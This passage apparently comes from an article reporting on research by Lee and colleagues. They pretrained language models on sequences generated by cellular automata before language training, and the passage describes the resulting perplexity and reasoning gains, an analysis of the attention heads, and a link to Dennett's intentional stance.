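Each sequence comes from a different rule and has up to 2,048 tokens, or about 54 steps of one automaton. To predict the next token, the model has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier steps. Lee and colleagues used 164 million of these tokens, enough for about 80,000 rules. Before the language training, they replaced only the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal vectors.

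The main measure was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. On several kinds of text, models trained on automata first ended with a perplexity about 4 to 6 per cent lower than models trained on text alone, and reached the same perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The largest reduction was 8.6 per cent, for a model with 400 million parameters. The models had up to 3 billion parameters, and the longest training used 98 billion tokens of text, far fewer than the trillions that leading models use.

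More surprisingly, the models that started with automata ended with a perplexity 5 per cent lower than another group that Lee and colleagues started on ten times as much data, 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. The share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and accuracy on a broader set of tasks with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. There was no statistically significant gain on a programming test.

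To find the source of the benefit, the researchers reset different parts of the model before the language training. Resetting the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, did the most harm. Compared with models with random weights, models trained on automata also had 22 times as many attention heads that look back for earlier occurrences of the current token. These heads are a plausible mechanism for learning rules from context, but random weights are a weak comparison. Counting such heads in models trained on the same amount of text would show whether automata are especially good at producing them.

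The most useful automaton runs for web text were irregular ones, which compressed to over half their original size. The most useful for computer code were more regular runs, which compressed to 30 to 40 per cent. Automata with two states per cell, as in Life, kept improving the models as the researchers added more data, but the benefit of those with ten or fifteen states levelled off.

The model trained on the automata learns the skill that carries over here, and the automata have no goals to pass on. Their rules are random, no loss function trains them toward a particular form, and nobody damages them. The filter probably removes most runs that would interest someone looking for agents, because it discards runs that are easy to compress, such as a single glider crossing an empty grid.

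Lee and colleagues draw on a theoretical argument that simple rules can produce gliders and collisions. According to this argument, a limited model cannot simulate these cell by cell, so it has to learn more abstract descriptions. If so, a network trained to predict Lenia might learn to represent a creature as one thing with a heading, and perhaps predict better by assuming that the creature will regain its form. That would test Dennett's stance with a machine as the observer. Lee and colleagues did not look for such representations, and their evidence concerns prediction scores and attention heads.
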